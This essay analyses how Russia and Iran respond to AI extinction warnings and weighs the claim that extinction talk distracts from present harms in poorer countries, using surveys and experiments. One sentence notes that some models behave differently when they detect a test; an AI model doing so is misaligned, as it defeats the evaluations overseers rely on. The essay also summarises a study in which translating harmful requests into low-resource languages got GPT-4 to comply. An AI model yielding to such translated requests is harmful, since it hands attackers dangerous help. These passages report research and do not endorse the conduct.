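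The Patriarch does not make AI policy, but the Church is a close ally of the Kremlin. State television's website reported his apocalyptic remarks without softening them, so the authorities evidently don't mind Russians hearing that AI may turn on humanity. Kirill and Putin differ on what to do about it. Kirill has asked the state to strictly control the development of neural networks, while Putin opposes excessive bans and wants AI in every part of the economy. The Church's most concrete recent proposal, from October 2026, is for Church and state to regulate AI-generated content together. Like Putin's plan to train models on Russian values, it concerns the content people get from AI.

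## Iran: a safety regulator as a threat to access

Ali Khamenei, Iran's Supreme Leader from 1989 until his death in 2026, feared that foreigners would decide which AI Iranians could have, whereas Vladimir Putin fears that they could switch off the AI that Russians use. Khamenei expected foreigners to control access through an international regulator, roughly the kind of body that many people who warn of extinction want to create.

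### The speech of 27 August 2024

Khamenei described this fear in Tehran, at his first meeting with President Masoud Pezeshkian's cabinet. According to *Première rencontre aprés la formation du nouveau gouvernement* (2024) ("First meeting after the formation of the new government"), a French summary on his website, leader.ir, he gave the ministers thirteen recommendations on subjects from inflation to the ageing population. He mentioned AI briefly, right after demanding firmer regulation of the internet.

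MEMRI's *Iran's Supreme Leader Khamenei* (2024) gives the fullest English translation of his remarks. Critics accuse MEMRI, a Washington organisation, of selecting the most hostile statements made in the Middle East, but Iranian sources support the substance of this translation. Khamenei marvelled at the speed of AI's progress and noted that Iran's military and civilian departments already used it. "When it comes to AI, being end-users is not an advantage," he said, because others control the technology's "deep layers". He warned that if Iran could not develop those layers itself, "tomorrow they might establish an IAEA-like body" for AI. Iranians would then need permission for some uses of AI and be denied it for others. "They are currently preparing for this," he added.

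The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Western proposals for an AI counterpart had been circulating for more than a year when Khamenei spoke.

The published versions of Khamenei's remarks differ on the regulator's motive. In MEMRI's translation, he predicts that a regulator will make Iranians ask permission, without saying that this is its purpose. The summary on his website describes "opportunists and world powers" setting up an agency that restricts other nations' access to strategic uses of AI, and is the only one of the three versions to mention a monopoly held by the most advanced countries. Iran News' *Leader Urges Iran’s Breakthrough in AI Technologies*, which draws on the Iranian news agency Tasnim, goes furthest and says that the regulator's founders would want to prevent countries' progress.

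In the passage on AI, Khamenei discussed the remedy that people worried about extinction and loss of control had proposed, but mentioned neither danger. He did not object to regulation as such, since in the same speech he asked ministers to write internet laws wherever they were missing. He also praised France for arresting a man who had broken its rules, probably Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, whom French police had detained three days earlier. The Times of Israel's *Iran’s Khamenei urges new government to impose tighter cyberspace controls* (2024) reports that Iran already heavily restricted its internet. Like Putin, Khamenei wanted strict rules written by his own state.

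### The nuclear precedent

Khamenei made the comparison with nuclear energy in a sentence or two, to ministers who knew the history. Spelled out, the reasoning runs:

1. A treaty promises a country the peaceful use of a technology if it accepts limits and inspection.
2. Powerful states use the inspections as leverage.
3. Sanctions follow.
4. Compliance does not protect the country or earn it a lasting reward.

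Therefore a country should master AI before anyone creates a regulator for it.

Iran had been promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Iran ratified in 1970, calls peaceful nuclear energy an "inalienable right" of its members. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers, including the United States, to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, which is enough for power stations, and to keep only a small stock. In return, the six powers would lift most of the sanctions connected with Iran's nuclear programme.

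Some evidence supports the claim about leverage. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's governing board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations, and Israel began bombing Iran the next day. Israel had prepared the attack long before, so the finding did not cause it, but Iranian officials said the agency had supplied a pretext. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Reporting breaches is an inspector's job, though, and the leverage belongs to the governments that act on the reports. An AI regulator would have the same problem, however neutral its staff.

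Sanctions did follow. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and the United Nations sanctions returned on 27 September 2025 after Britain, France and Germany used a clause in the deal. The clause let any participant complain of serious non-compliance, which would bring the UN sanctions back unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block the sanctions' return.

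Khamenei's case is strongest on whether Iran was rewarded for complying with the nuclear deal. IAEA inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits when President Trump withdrew the United States. Iran did benefit at first, as its oil exports roughly doubled after sanctions were lifted, but the benefit lasted only about two years because a single government could end it. *Leader green lights ‘engagement’, nixes trust in enemy*, an article in the state news agency's English-language paper, Iran Daily, mentions both the warning about an AI agency and the American withdrawal.

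The war that began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli airstrikes is weaker evidence. One of those strikes killed Khamenei, according to Space War's *Mojtaba Khamenei*, an AFP report. By then Iran had not kept to the deal's limits for years, so the war shows what can happen to a country without a nuclear weapon, but not to one that complies.

### The case that Iran brought it on itself

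American and European officials, by contrast, say the restrictions exist because Iran concealed nuclear activities. Iran built an enrichment plant at Natanz without telling the inspectors, and an exile group exposed it in 2002. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had carried out coordinated activities relevant to a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003.

Iran's later conduct supports this too. ABC News' *Iran's supreme leader opens door to negotiations with United States*, published on the day of the speech, reports that since the deal's collapse Iran had dropped all its limits and was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent that weapons need. The IAEA's cameras had also been disrupted. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran’s Supreme Leader Opens Door to Negotiations with US* reports that the State Department, when asked about Khamenei's remarks, said Iran should "stop nuclear escalations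 and start meaningfully cooperating with the IAEA". In September 2025, two weeks before UN sanctions were due to return, Khamenei's office again refused to halt enrichment, according to *Khamenei's office rejects calls to halt uranium enrichment, missile program* (2025) from Iran International, a London-based broadcaster hostile to the Islamic Republic. The broadcaster's *US sanctions Iranian entities engaged in drone sales and missile procurement* (2025) reports that the US Treasury justified further measures by citing Iran's "aggressive and reckless proliferation" of weapons, which has little to do with civilian technology.

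Iran broke faith first if the dispute is dated from 2002, but under the 2015 deal the United States did, leaving in 2018, more than a year before Iran first exceeded the deal's limits in July 2019. The American exit matters more for judging a future AI regulator. Iran's earlier concealment explains why other states wanted inspections, but a government deciding whether to accept a regulator needs to know whether the promises made to it will hold once inspectors report that it has complied.

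Even if all four premises are true, Khamenei's advice doesn't follow easily from them. Iran had mastered enrichment by the time the UN sanctions returned, but it was still sanctioned and bombed. Its mastery did win it better terms, because the 2015 deal allowed some enrichment on Iranian soil, which Washington had earlier refused to accept. The nuclear record therefore suggests that mastering a technology strengthens a country's position in negotiations over permission but doesn't remove the need for permission.

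Khamenei also did not rule out negotiation. In the same speech, he told ministers not to trust the enemy but said that dealing with the enemy on some matters did not contradict this. The United States Institute of Peace's *New Negotiations?* notes that he spoke similarly in 2013, at the start of the talks that produced the nuclear deal. His suspicion of an AI agency is therefore weak evidence that Iran would refuse to join one.

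### Where uranium and AI differ

The comparison works best for hardware. Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, as only a few countries supply enriched uranium, and a large data centre is about as hard to hide as an enrichment plant. Both technologies have civilian and military uses, so a supplier can cite security when it refuses to sell. Controls on AI could also divide states into two classes, as the nuclear treaty does by letting five countries keep weapons that it forbids to the rest. If governments stopped the development of stronger AI, the United States and China would keep the best models, and Iran would have little more than it has now. This is the most persuasive part of Khamenei's worry, and it applies even if the regulator has good intentions.

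The comparison fails for software. A reactor uses up its fuel and needs more, but anyone can copy a downloadable model indefinitely. Several of the best downloadable models come from China, and no agency could take back the copies already in Iran. Inspectors can also measure how enriched a uranium sample is, but nobody has an instrument that measures how dangerous an AI model is, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

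The most important difference is who would face inspection. The IAEA does most of its checking in countries without nuclear weapons, because the treaty aims to stop them from getting any. A regulator created to prevent loss of control would have to start with the most capable systems, which are in American and Chinese laboratories. Iran would have little for it to inspect and would share in the protection, because a superintelligence that escaped from a laboratory in California would be as dangerous to Tehran as to anywhere else. Khamenei's argument leaves out this benefit because he didn't consider that kind of danger. An agency concerned with misuse would be much closer to the one he described, since the United States would certainly want it to look at Iranian hackers and weapons designers.

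Iranians' access to AI also already depends on American permission. American law restricts the sale of advanced chips to Iran, and the main American AI companies do not offer their services there. A treaty that guaranteed some access in return for inspection could improve on that, at least on paper. Khamenei would presumably have objected that the nuclear deal was also an improvement only on paper.

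### What Iran has built

Khamenei had wanted Iran to be an AI power since at least November 2021, when he called AI "an important and futuristic issue" and urged Iran to enter the world's top ten, according to the American security company Recorded Future. The government opened a National AI Organization under the president in July 2024, a month before Khamenei's speech. Iran International reported that the organization still had no final charter in January 2025 and that Iran ranked 94th of 193 countries in an index of governments' readiness for AI.

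Officials prefer a different ranking. In June 2026 Hossein Afshin, the vice president for science, put Iran among the top 12 to 14 countries in AI "knowledge creation", according to a Message of Wisdom blog post, *Iran ranks among world's top 14 countries in AI knowledge creation* (2026). Both rankings may be fair, since a country can publish many research papers and have little computing power to apply them. Afshin said that insufficient computing infrastructure had long been one of the main obstacles to turning Iranian science into products.

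Iran is also short of money for AI. In April 2025 the communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, said that Saudi Arabia was investing about $20 billion in AI and related infrastructure, the United Arab Emirates $1.4 billion and Iran less than $50 million, according to Filterwatch, a project that monitors internet controls in Iran. Hashemi may have had a reason to exaggerate the gap, such as seeking a larger budget, but even a tenfold error would leave Iran far behind.

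Iranian universities have built more modest systems. In August 2025 the Tehran daily *Farhikhtegan* covered the unveiling of AI assistants for government ministers, a project of Afshin's office. One of them, Tusa, was built at K. N. Toosi University and answers the energy ministry's questions in Persian or English, drawing on 800 laws and 10,000 documents. Such a tool could save officials a lot of time, but it is close to the end use that Khamenei warned ministers not to mistake for mastery.

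Iran's state hackers also use foreign AI. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) describes how the group CyberAv3ngers used ChatGPT to research industrial control equipment and how APT42 used Google's Gemini to debug code and prepare phishing messages. It concludes that AI sped up what these groups already did without giving them new abilities. Blocking a country from a service evidently does not stop the people its government most wants to equip. Ordinary Iranian students and programmers probably lose more, because they have fewer ways round the blocks and their own government also filters the internet.

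### After Khamenei

Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him in 2026. AFP reported in June that he has repeated his father's confrontational ideology in written messages. Like his father, he has also been willing to negotiate with the United States without trusting it. Axios' *Iran's supreme leader says he authorized deal, direct talks with U.S* (2026) reports that he approved direct talks after the two countries signed a memorandum in June, but warned that talking did not mean agreeing with Washington.

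Mojtaba's best-known remarks on AI concern policing. In October he told the police, whose commanders American and Israeli forces had attacked, that they needed more staff, equipment and new technology, including AI to analyse data. Gooya News, a Persian site run from abroad, carried the message. *Iran's supreme leader calls for greater use of AI to strengthen security* (The National, 2026) reports that Iran's push to put AI into its defence systems sped up after the confrontation with Israel in 2024. Later in October he told scientific and sports medallists that Iran's strength rested on scientific authority, according to *Leader outlines roadmap for an ‘ever-stronger Iran’* (2026) from Press TV, the state's English-language broadcaster. His father said similar things, but these remarks don't show whether Mojtaba also fears an AI regulator.

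The war has given Iranian officials a more immediate danger to talk about. *The National* notes that the United States has used AI in its attacks on Iran since February. On 16 September, four days after Dario Amodei's essay, Press TV's *Iran warns AI could become apparatus of ‘invisible dictatorship’* (2026) reported an Iranian warning about domination through AI and its use in warfare. Press TV's tags link the report to the science minister, the war in Gaza and a forum on the ethics of AI, so the warning probably came from a speech planned well before the essay appeared. Like Putin's "digital totalitarianism" two weeks later, "invisible dictatorship" describes people ruling other people through AI that works as intended.

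Iran is open to the same charge. An Iranian protester might well agree that AI can serve an invisible dictatorship, but apply the phrase to Iran's own government. Recorded Future judges that AI surveillance, which the authorities introduced during and after the 2022 protests, probably helped them violently suppress unrest in January 2026. It says some of the technology came from Russian and Chinese suppliers.

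President Pezeshkian speaks about AI mainly as an economic tool. On 2 December, Press TV's *Pezeshkian urges practical deployment of AI to boost productivity* (2026) reported his hope that AI would raise output in Iran's main industries.

### Extinction warnings in Iranian media

Iranian newspapers and officials have discussed several dangers of AI. In June 2024 a writer in *Iran Daily* worried that the technology was dividing countries into "leaders" and "followers", and argued that rulers should learn more about AI because the environments it deals with are chaotic and highly unpredictable. Another *Iran Daily* piece covered people's fear of losing their jobs. *Farhikhtegan* reported on a May 2025 conference in Tehran that discussed AI's effects on culture, education and social norms. In July the newspaper presented the Trump administration's AI plan as part of an American race for global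 dominance.

Some officials see AI mainly as a weapon in the "cognitive war", the contest over what people believe. The OECD's *Iranian Official Advocates AI Use in Cognitive Warfare Against Adversaries* (2024) summarises a report from the state news agency IRNA in which an official called for maximum use of AI against enemy plots in this war.

Clerics have also treated AI as a tool. *Iran Seminary Urges Candidates to Use AI to Influence Voters* (Goudarzi, 2024) reports that a technology official of the seminaries advised presidential candidates to shape public opinion with AI amid apparent voter apathy. In 2023 the head of a state-linked technology body in the holy city of Qom told the *Financial Times* that robots could not replace senior clerics but could help them issue a fatwa, or religious ruling, in hours instead of weeks. Unlike Patriarch Kirill in Moscow, neither man spoke of the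 end of the world.

The nearest Iranian counterpart to the loss-of-control argument comes from health policy. In a statement to a regional meeting of the World Health Organization, published by WHO as *RC71 Agenda item 2a Iran Panel Discussion*, Iran's delegation said that health workers must make the final decisions, because otherwise they would gradually lose their skills and nobody would be able to monitor or evaluate the AI's performance. This resembles the premise that people may fail to notice and correct an AI's faults, although here the cause is that staff forget how to check a system that has no aims of its own. A hospital could lose oversight in this way long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

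Little of the Iranian material that reaches foreign readers discusses extinction itself. This is poor evidence that Iranians have ignored the warning, because much debate takes place in Persian journals, seminaries and Telegram channels, and internet blackouts in 2026 cut off much of what outsiders normally see. The scarcity could also mean that censors dislike the subject, editors are busy with a war, or readers find the danger remote. At most it suggests that the extinction warning is not a main theme of what the Iranian state tells the rest of the world. Its delegates have made other requests, such as the equitable access that deputy minister Ehsan Chitsaz asked for at the India AI summit of 2026, as *Iran Minister Praises PM Modi's AI Vision, Sees Strong India-Iran Alignment* reports.

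### Belarus, North Korea and Cuba

Other heavily sanctioned states' statements on AI have mostly been about weapons. Belarus voted with Russia against the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons in December 2023 and December 2024, and North Korea joined them the second time. Iran abstained on both. In March 2025 the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, watched tests of AI-equipped attack drones and said that unmanned equipment and AI should have top priority in modernising the armed forces.

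Cuba has lived under an American embargo for more than sixty years, yet it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons for over a decade. Like Iran, it complains about technological monopolies, and it did so at a 2023 summit of developing countries that it hosted in Havana. Sanctions alone therefore do not make a government hostile to international limits on AI. Cuba has no prospect of building autonomous weapons and has a powerful neighbour that might, so it would lose almost nothing from a ban. Iran would lose more because it makes and exports attack drones.

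## The claim that extinction talk distracts from present harms

Russian and Iranian officials mostly answer the extinction warning by pointing to a different danger, domination by foreigners. Critics who write from or about the Global South often complain instead about how much room the warning takes up. AI already hurts people in poorer countries, they say, and talk of extinction draws attention and money away from them. Set out in steps, this distraction argument runs:

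1. Attention, money and regulators' time are limited.
2. AI is certainly doing harm now, and much of that harm falls on poorer countries.
3. Talk of extinction absorbs attention, money and time that present harms would otherwise get.
4. A certain harm in the present deserves priority over an uncertain one in the future.

Therefore talk of extinction should give way.

The first premise is true, but it supports the argument less than it seems to, because total attention to AI can grow. Fear of extinction might draw attention from subjects unrelated to AI, or bring in people who then learn about AI's other harms. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, which is a claim about cause and effect that researchers can test.

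### Who makes the argument

The argument became prominent in the West soon after the Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023. The following month *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a similar case in *Scientific American*. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, later disputed the *Nature* editorial. A committee of the British House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

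Timnit Gebru, an Ethiopian-born computer scientist who works in the United States, had objected earlier, in March 2023, when she, Bender and two colleagues criticised an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They said fantasies of utopia or apocalypse distracted people from exploited workers, data theft and the concentration of power.

Singh and Vale make the fullest version of the claim for poorer countries in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, an essay for the AI Now Institute in New York. They argue that people in the Global South already face military, economic and environmental dangers as serious as those in the extinction literature. They build on the Indian legal scholar Chinmayi Arun, who wrote about AI in the Global South before the warnings of 2023. Paola Ricaurte of Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico has described AI as a source of violence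 against most of the world's people. Arun and Ricaurte mainly supply the second premise. Dong Ting's complaint about Silicon Valley's place in American talk of existential risk is closer to the third.

Singh and Vale wrote from universities in Edinburgh and Leiden, and Gebru works in California. Their writing is therefore weak evidence of what people in Lagos or Lima worry about, though their arguments may still be right.

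### Harms that have already arrived

Some of the harms are beyond serious dispute. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) cites reports of AI surveillance of journalists, politicians and activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe, and reports that the Israeli military has used a system called the Gospel to help identify targets. In January 2023 *Time* reported that Kenyan workers earned less than two dollars an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help OpenAI make ChatGPT less toxic.

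Models also work worse in languages with little training data. In 2023 researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into several such languages, including Zulu. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to at least one translation for 79 per cent of the requests, but did so for less than 1 per cent when they were in English. This already harms Zulu speakers, who get a less safe product, and it also worries people who fear catastrophic misuse, since an attacker can use a translation tool.

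Other items on the critics' lists are less certain. Singh and Vale mention a drone in Libya that a United Nations panel described as able to attack without a link to its operator. The panel did not establish that the drone had killed anyone on its own. A Turkish company made it, which complicates Singh and Vale's picture of weapons built in the North and used in the South. They also warned that chatbots could replace call-centre workers in places such as the Philippines. Five years later, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) reports that call-centre employment worldwide has fallen 5.3 per cent from its December 2023 peak. But the Philippine industry association says its firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to *The Straits Times*.

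Economic harm to poor countries is therefore partly a forecast, like extinction, though a much better supported one. Global Issues' *The Risks Artificial Intelligence Pose for the Global South* (2025) explains how this harm could happen. Poor countries have plenty of labour and little capital, while rich countries pay for most new technology and have no reason to invest in kinds that need many workers. As AI spreads, poor countries could lose the advantage of cheap labour.

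The fourth premise also needs more support than the word "certain". If AI had a 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected death toll would be 80 million, far more than anyone attributes to AI today. *Big bang, low bar* defends the principle that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. But a made-up probability can give an equally alarming result, so critics may reasonably ask where the 1 per cent came from. The calculation shows that certainty alone doesn't settle the matter, though it gives no reason to neglect the Kenyan workers.

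### Three versions of the complaint

People who call extinction talk a distraction may mean any of three things:

- Crowding out: people and institutions that worry about extinction pay less attention to present harms.
- Corporate authority: the warnings make a few companies look like the only ones who understand the danger, so governments let them shape the rules.
- Fears of the rich: the warnings define what threatens "humanity" by what prosperous people are afraid of losing, and treat ruin elsewhere as a lesser matter.

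Evidence against crowding out does not refute the other two claims. A company could gain influence over regulation while the public remained just as worried about biased software, and a definition can be unfair even if nobody's attention shifts.

### The experiments of Hoes and Gilardi

The best direct test of whether extinction talk distracts from present harms is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists from the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

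The researchers assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about AI's immediate harms, and a third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

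The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also crowded out concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed. Its last column gives the probability of a difference that large arising by chance if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses tested.

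| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
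| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven changes is in the direction the critics predict. Its p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the change disappeared in the third experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every kind of outcome instead of one at random. However, the third experiment had no British participants, so an effect specific to Britain is still possible. In all groups, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

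A few alarming headlines probably don't make Americans care less about bias or lost jobs, which is a narrower result than the study's title suggests. Participants read five headlines once and answered immediately, whereas critics worry about years of coverage. A person can also rate every danger highly, but a ministry with six officials can't assign all six to each one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as humanlike, similarly counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

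Hoes and Gilardi did not recruit anyone in the Global South. A Kenyan reader who has heard little about AI might respond more strongly to a frightening headline than their participants did, or might find the threat too remote to matter.

### Summits, money and newspapers

Institutions have to choose which risks to prioritise, and some have chosen as the critics describe. At Bletchley in 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk concerned misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and the fourth concerned AI's effects on society. The British organisers said other bodies were better placed to deal with bias and job losses. The narrower scope of the 2026 international safety report is another example. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented social and environmental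 harms less visible.

Other evidence counts against the claim that extinction warnings crowd out present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and displaced workers as well as tests of the most powerful models. Two days later, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for AI that serves the public interest, including work on present harms. The summits moved on to economic opportunity in Paris and to development in India. When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025 and said it would not focus on bias, the government cited national security and crime, so concern about extinction was probably not the reason.

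None of this shows what the same people would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction, and all the money in the example is American. The argument's main claim is about poorer countries, so comparable figures for public budgets in Nairobi, Delhi or São Paulo would test it better.

Researchers who work on AI don't seem preoccupied with extinction either. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 per cent named existential risk as their greatest worry, and that it was not among the ten most common concerns. This doesn't show that the rest dismiss the risk, since someone whose greatest worry is misinformation may also worry about extinction.

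Newspapers also have limited space. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language news articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024. They used GPT-4o to list and sort the negative effects each article described, which left 16,312 articles from 27 countries. Of these, 50.6 per cent covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, 13.6 per cent covered privacy, 13.0 per cent covered discrimination, and only 7.24 per cent covered existential risks.

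Environmental damage received less coverage, at 1.86 per cent, roughly a quarter of the figure for extinction. Right-wing outlets covered extinction the most (9.1 per cent) and the environment the least (0.7 per cent), while the figures for left-wing outlets were 6.8 and 2.4 per cent. This pattern is consistent with extinction stories crowding out environmental ones, but right-wing editors may simply dislike environmental stories. If any present harm is neglected, it is environmental damage, and Singh and Vale are right to include mining and electronic waste.

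### Whether extinction is a Western fear

Allaham and colleagues found extinction discussed in 9.0 per cent of newspaper articles from both Europe and the Middle East, and in 6.7 per cent of North American ones. Africa had the lowest share of the six regions and the highest share for societal risks, 55.6 per cent. The African figures support critics who say that only Westerners fear extinction. The Middle Eastern figure may not count against them, because many of the region's English-language newspapers are Israeli. The sample has no articles in Arabic, Hindi or Swahili, and none from Latin America.

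*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, compares six countries using a category for AI safety, failures and limitations. The category covers AI that pursues its own goals or has dangerous abilities, but also ordinary unreliability, so it is much broader than extinction. GlobeScan, a research consultancy, asked a more general question about danger. Its *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) gives the share of Generation Z (people born from about the late 1990s) who call the dangers of AI "very serious". The table shows both sets of figures.

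| Country | Young people who call AI's dangers "very serious" | Articles on AI risks that cover safety and failures |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 40% | 20.1% |
| India | 40% | 14.8% |
| South Africa | 39% | 18.4% |
| Indonesia | 39% | Not studied |
| Kenya | 34% | Not studied |
| Australia | 34% | 14.4% |
| United Kingdom | 30% | 18.9% |
| Nigeria | 28% | Not studied |
| Brazil | 23% | Not studied |
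| France | 18% | Not studied |
| Japan | 12% | Not studied |

Neither column shows a split between Western and non-Western countries. India's press figure is similar to Australia's, and its figure for young people's worries is similar to that of the United States. South Africa's press figure is close to Britain's, but it is based on only 206 articles, so it could easily be five points too high or too low.

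Surveys of general mood point the other way. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, interviewed people face to face in countries such as Kenya, Nigeria, India and Indonesia for *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). According to IT-Online, a South African news site, about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with a median of 34 per cent across 25 countries. Brazil is the only one of the five in the Global South. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert and colleagues, 2026) extended the survey to 37 countries and again found concern especially widespread in rich ones. Gallup also polled 37 countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports high levels of worry in the West, and *Adults worldwide feel more positive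 on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults felt positive than negative in 34 of the 37.

However, people can be both hopeful about a technology and afraid of it. Public First, a British research company, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that losing human control over advanced AI was among the most common fears, along with unemployment and misuse. Nigerians were the most positive about AI's effect on society, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the share of Indians who are nervous about AI rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the largest rise in any country surveyed, while excitement rose by two points.

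In August 2024, a poll for The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded, asked 10,659 people in the United States, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia about global threats. The Elders' *Existential threats* reports that 60 per cent saw AI as a significant threat, fewer than the 76 per cent who worried about climate change, and that 65 per cent wanted more international governance of AI. But 81 per cent worried about jobs and 80 per cent about cyberattacks, so many of those who saw AI as a threat may have had these in mind.

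The most direct polling question about extinction was asked only in six Western countries. The Azerbaijani site Vesti.az reports that in Politico's 2026 poll, between 55 and 65 per cent of people in each country rated the risk of AI destroying humanity as moderate or higher. The poll doesn't show how Kenyans or Indonesians would answer. In the Pew survey, 53 per cent of Japanese adults had heard a lot about AI, compared with only 12 per cent of Kenyans. Where few people have heard much about AI, low concern doesn't show that they have considered the danger and judged it unreal.

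Together, the surveys suggest that people in poorer countries also worry about dangerous or uncontrolled AI, but see more to gain from AI than people in rich countries do.

### Companies and the power to define the danger

The version of the complaint aimed at companies could be true even if nobody worried less about present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* asks whether extinction talk caused the effects that critics blame on it. Investment in AI rose, for example, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. The paper also points out that companies often talk about immediate harms, which can damage their brands, and that OpenAI's agreements with departing staff restricted every kind of criticism. It accepts that executives who resist regulation and recommend self-regulation could divert attention from present harms.

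These answers address the worry about distraction better than the worry about companies' authority. A company can discuss every kind of harm and still become the government's main adviser on all of them. At the Bletchley summit, the heads of the leading laboratories sat with ministers, and few states without a laboratory can check what these executives tell them. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2024) describe how AI governance centres on the Global North and leaves out priorities from elsewhere. For a regulator in Accra, the problem is that foreign firms employ the experts and own the models and test results.

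Company executives have used the distraction argument too. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out nearer challenges. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called the debate about extinction an absurd use of people's time. Meta offered its models for free download, which rules against catastrophic AI might well have restricted. Both warnings and reassurances can suit somebody's business, so a ministry has reason to want advisers who work for neither side, and asking people to stop discussing extinction wouldn't provide them.

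Singh and Vale make the strongest case that extinction warnings reflect the fears of the rich. They note that research on extinction pictures a single blow, such as an asteroid or a runaway superintelligence. They say such a disaster is easy to imagine and appeals to our pride in human ingenuity, while the collapse of an export industry is neither tidy nor exciting. They argue that whether a danger is existential depends on how vulnerable a society is as well as on the hazard, and that a country without unemployment benefits may not survive what a rich one can absorb. They also use one of Nick Bostrom's own categories against him, "flawed realisation", which he counts as an existential catastrophe and defines as a future in which humanity reaches technological maturity in an irreparably bad way. Singh and Vale say that a future in which people avoid a hostile superintelligence by accepting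 ecological collapse and mass misery in the South should qualify.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) makes the same complaint more sharply, accusing wealthy parties of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It still says existential risks should not be dismissed entirely, and points to misinformation campaigns in Kenya, which began before today's language models.

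The complaint about definitions is largely right. Philosophers and technologists in a few rich countries chose the vocabulary, and they often use "humanity" to mean humanity's distant future. But extinction itself is not a concern only for rich countries, since an event that killed everyone would kill the people of the South too. Singh and Vale go too far when they call present dangers equal in magnitude to extinction. Their argument better supports adding present dangers to the list than removing extinction from it.

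### The case for concern in poorer countries

Some researchers from the Global South draw the opposite conclusion from the same vulnerabilities. Cecil Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, a research group with roots in Kenya, and studies at Cambridge. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, had already considered what countries without frontier laboratories could contribute to the governance of catastrophic risk. The 2024 paper that Abungu wrote with Marie Victoire Iradukunda and others argues that these countries must take advanced AI seriously for their own sake. Its reasoning is roughly:

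1. AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work will reach every country.
2. Countries with weak institutions, frequent wars and economies built on cheap labour will suffer more from it.
3. No government can keep it out alone, because people can get round a blocked website and the data centres are usually abroad.
4. It is easier to influence such AI while companies are still developing it.

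So these governments should act now, and should study advanced AI specifically, since general concern about AI won't be enough.

Abungu and colleagues describe six risks, which depend on loss of control to very different degrees.

| Risk | Why poorer countries are more exposed | Does AI have to escape control? |
|---|---|---|
| Economic decline | Exports rely on cheap labour that AI could replace | No |
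| Deadlier wars | Armed conflicts are common, and foreign powers supply weapons to the sides | No |
| Lasting dictatorship | Courts and data-protection laws are weak, and many people remember recent repression | No |
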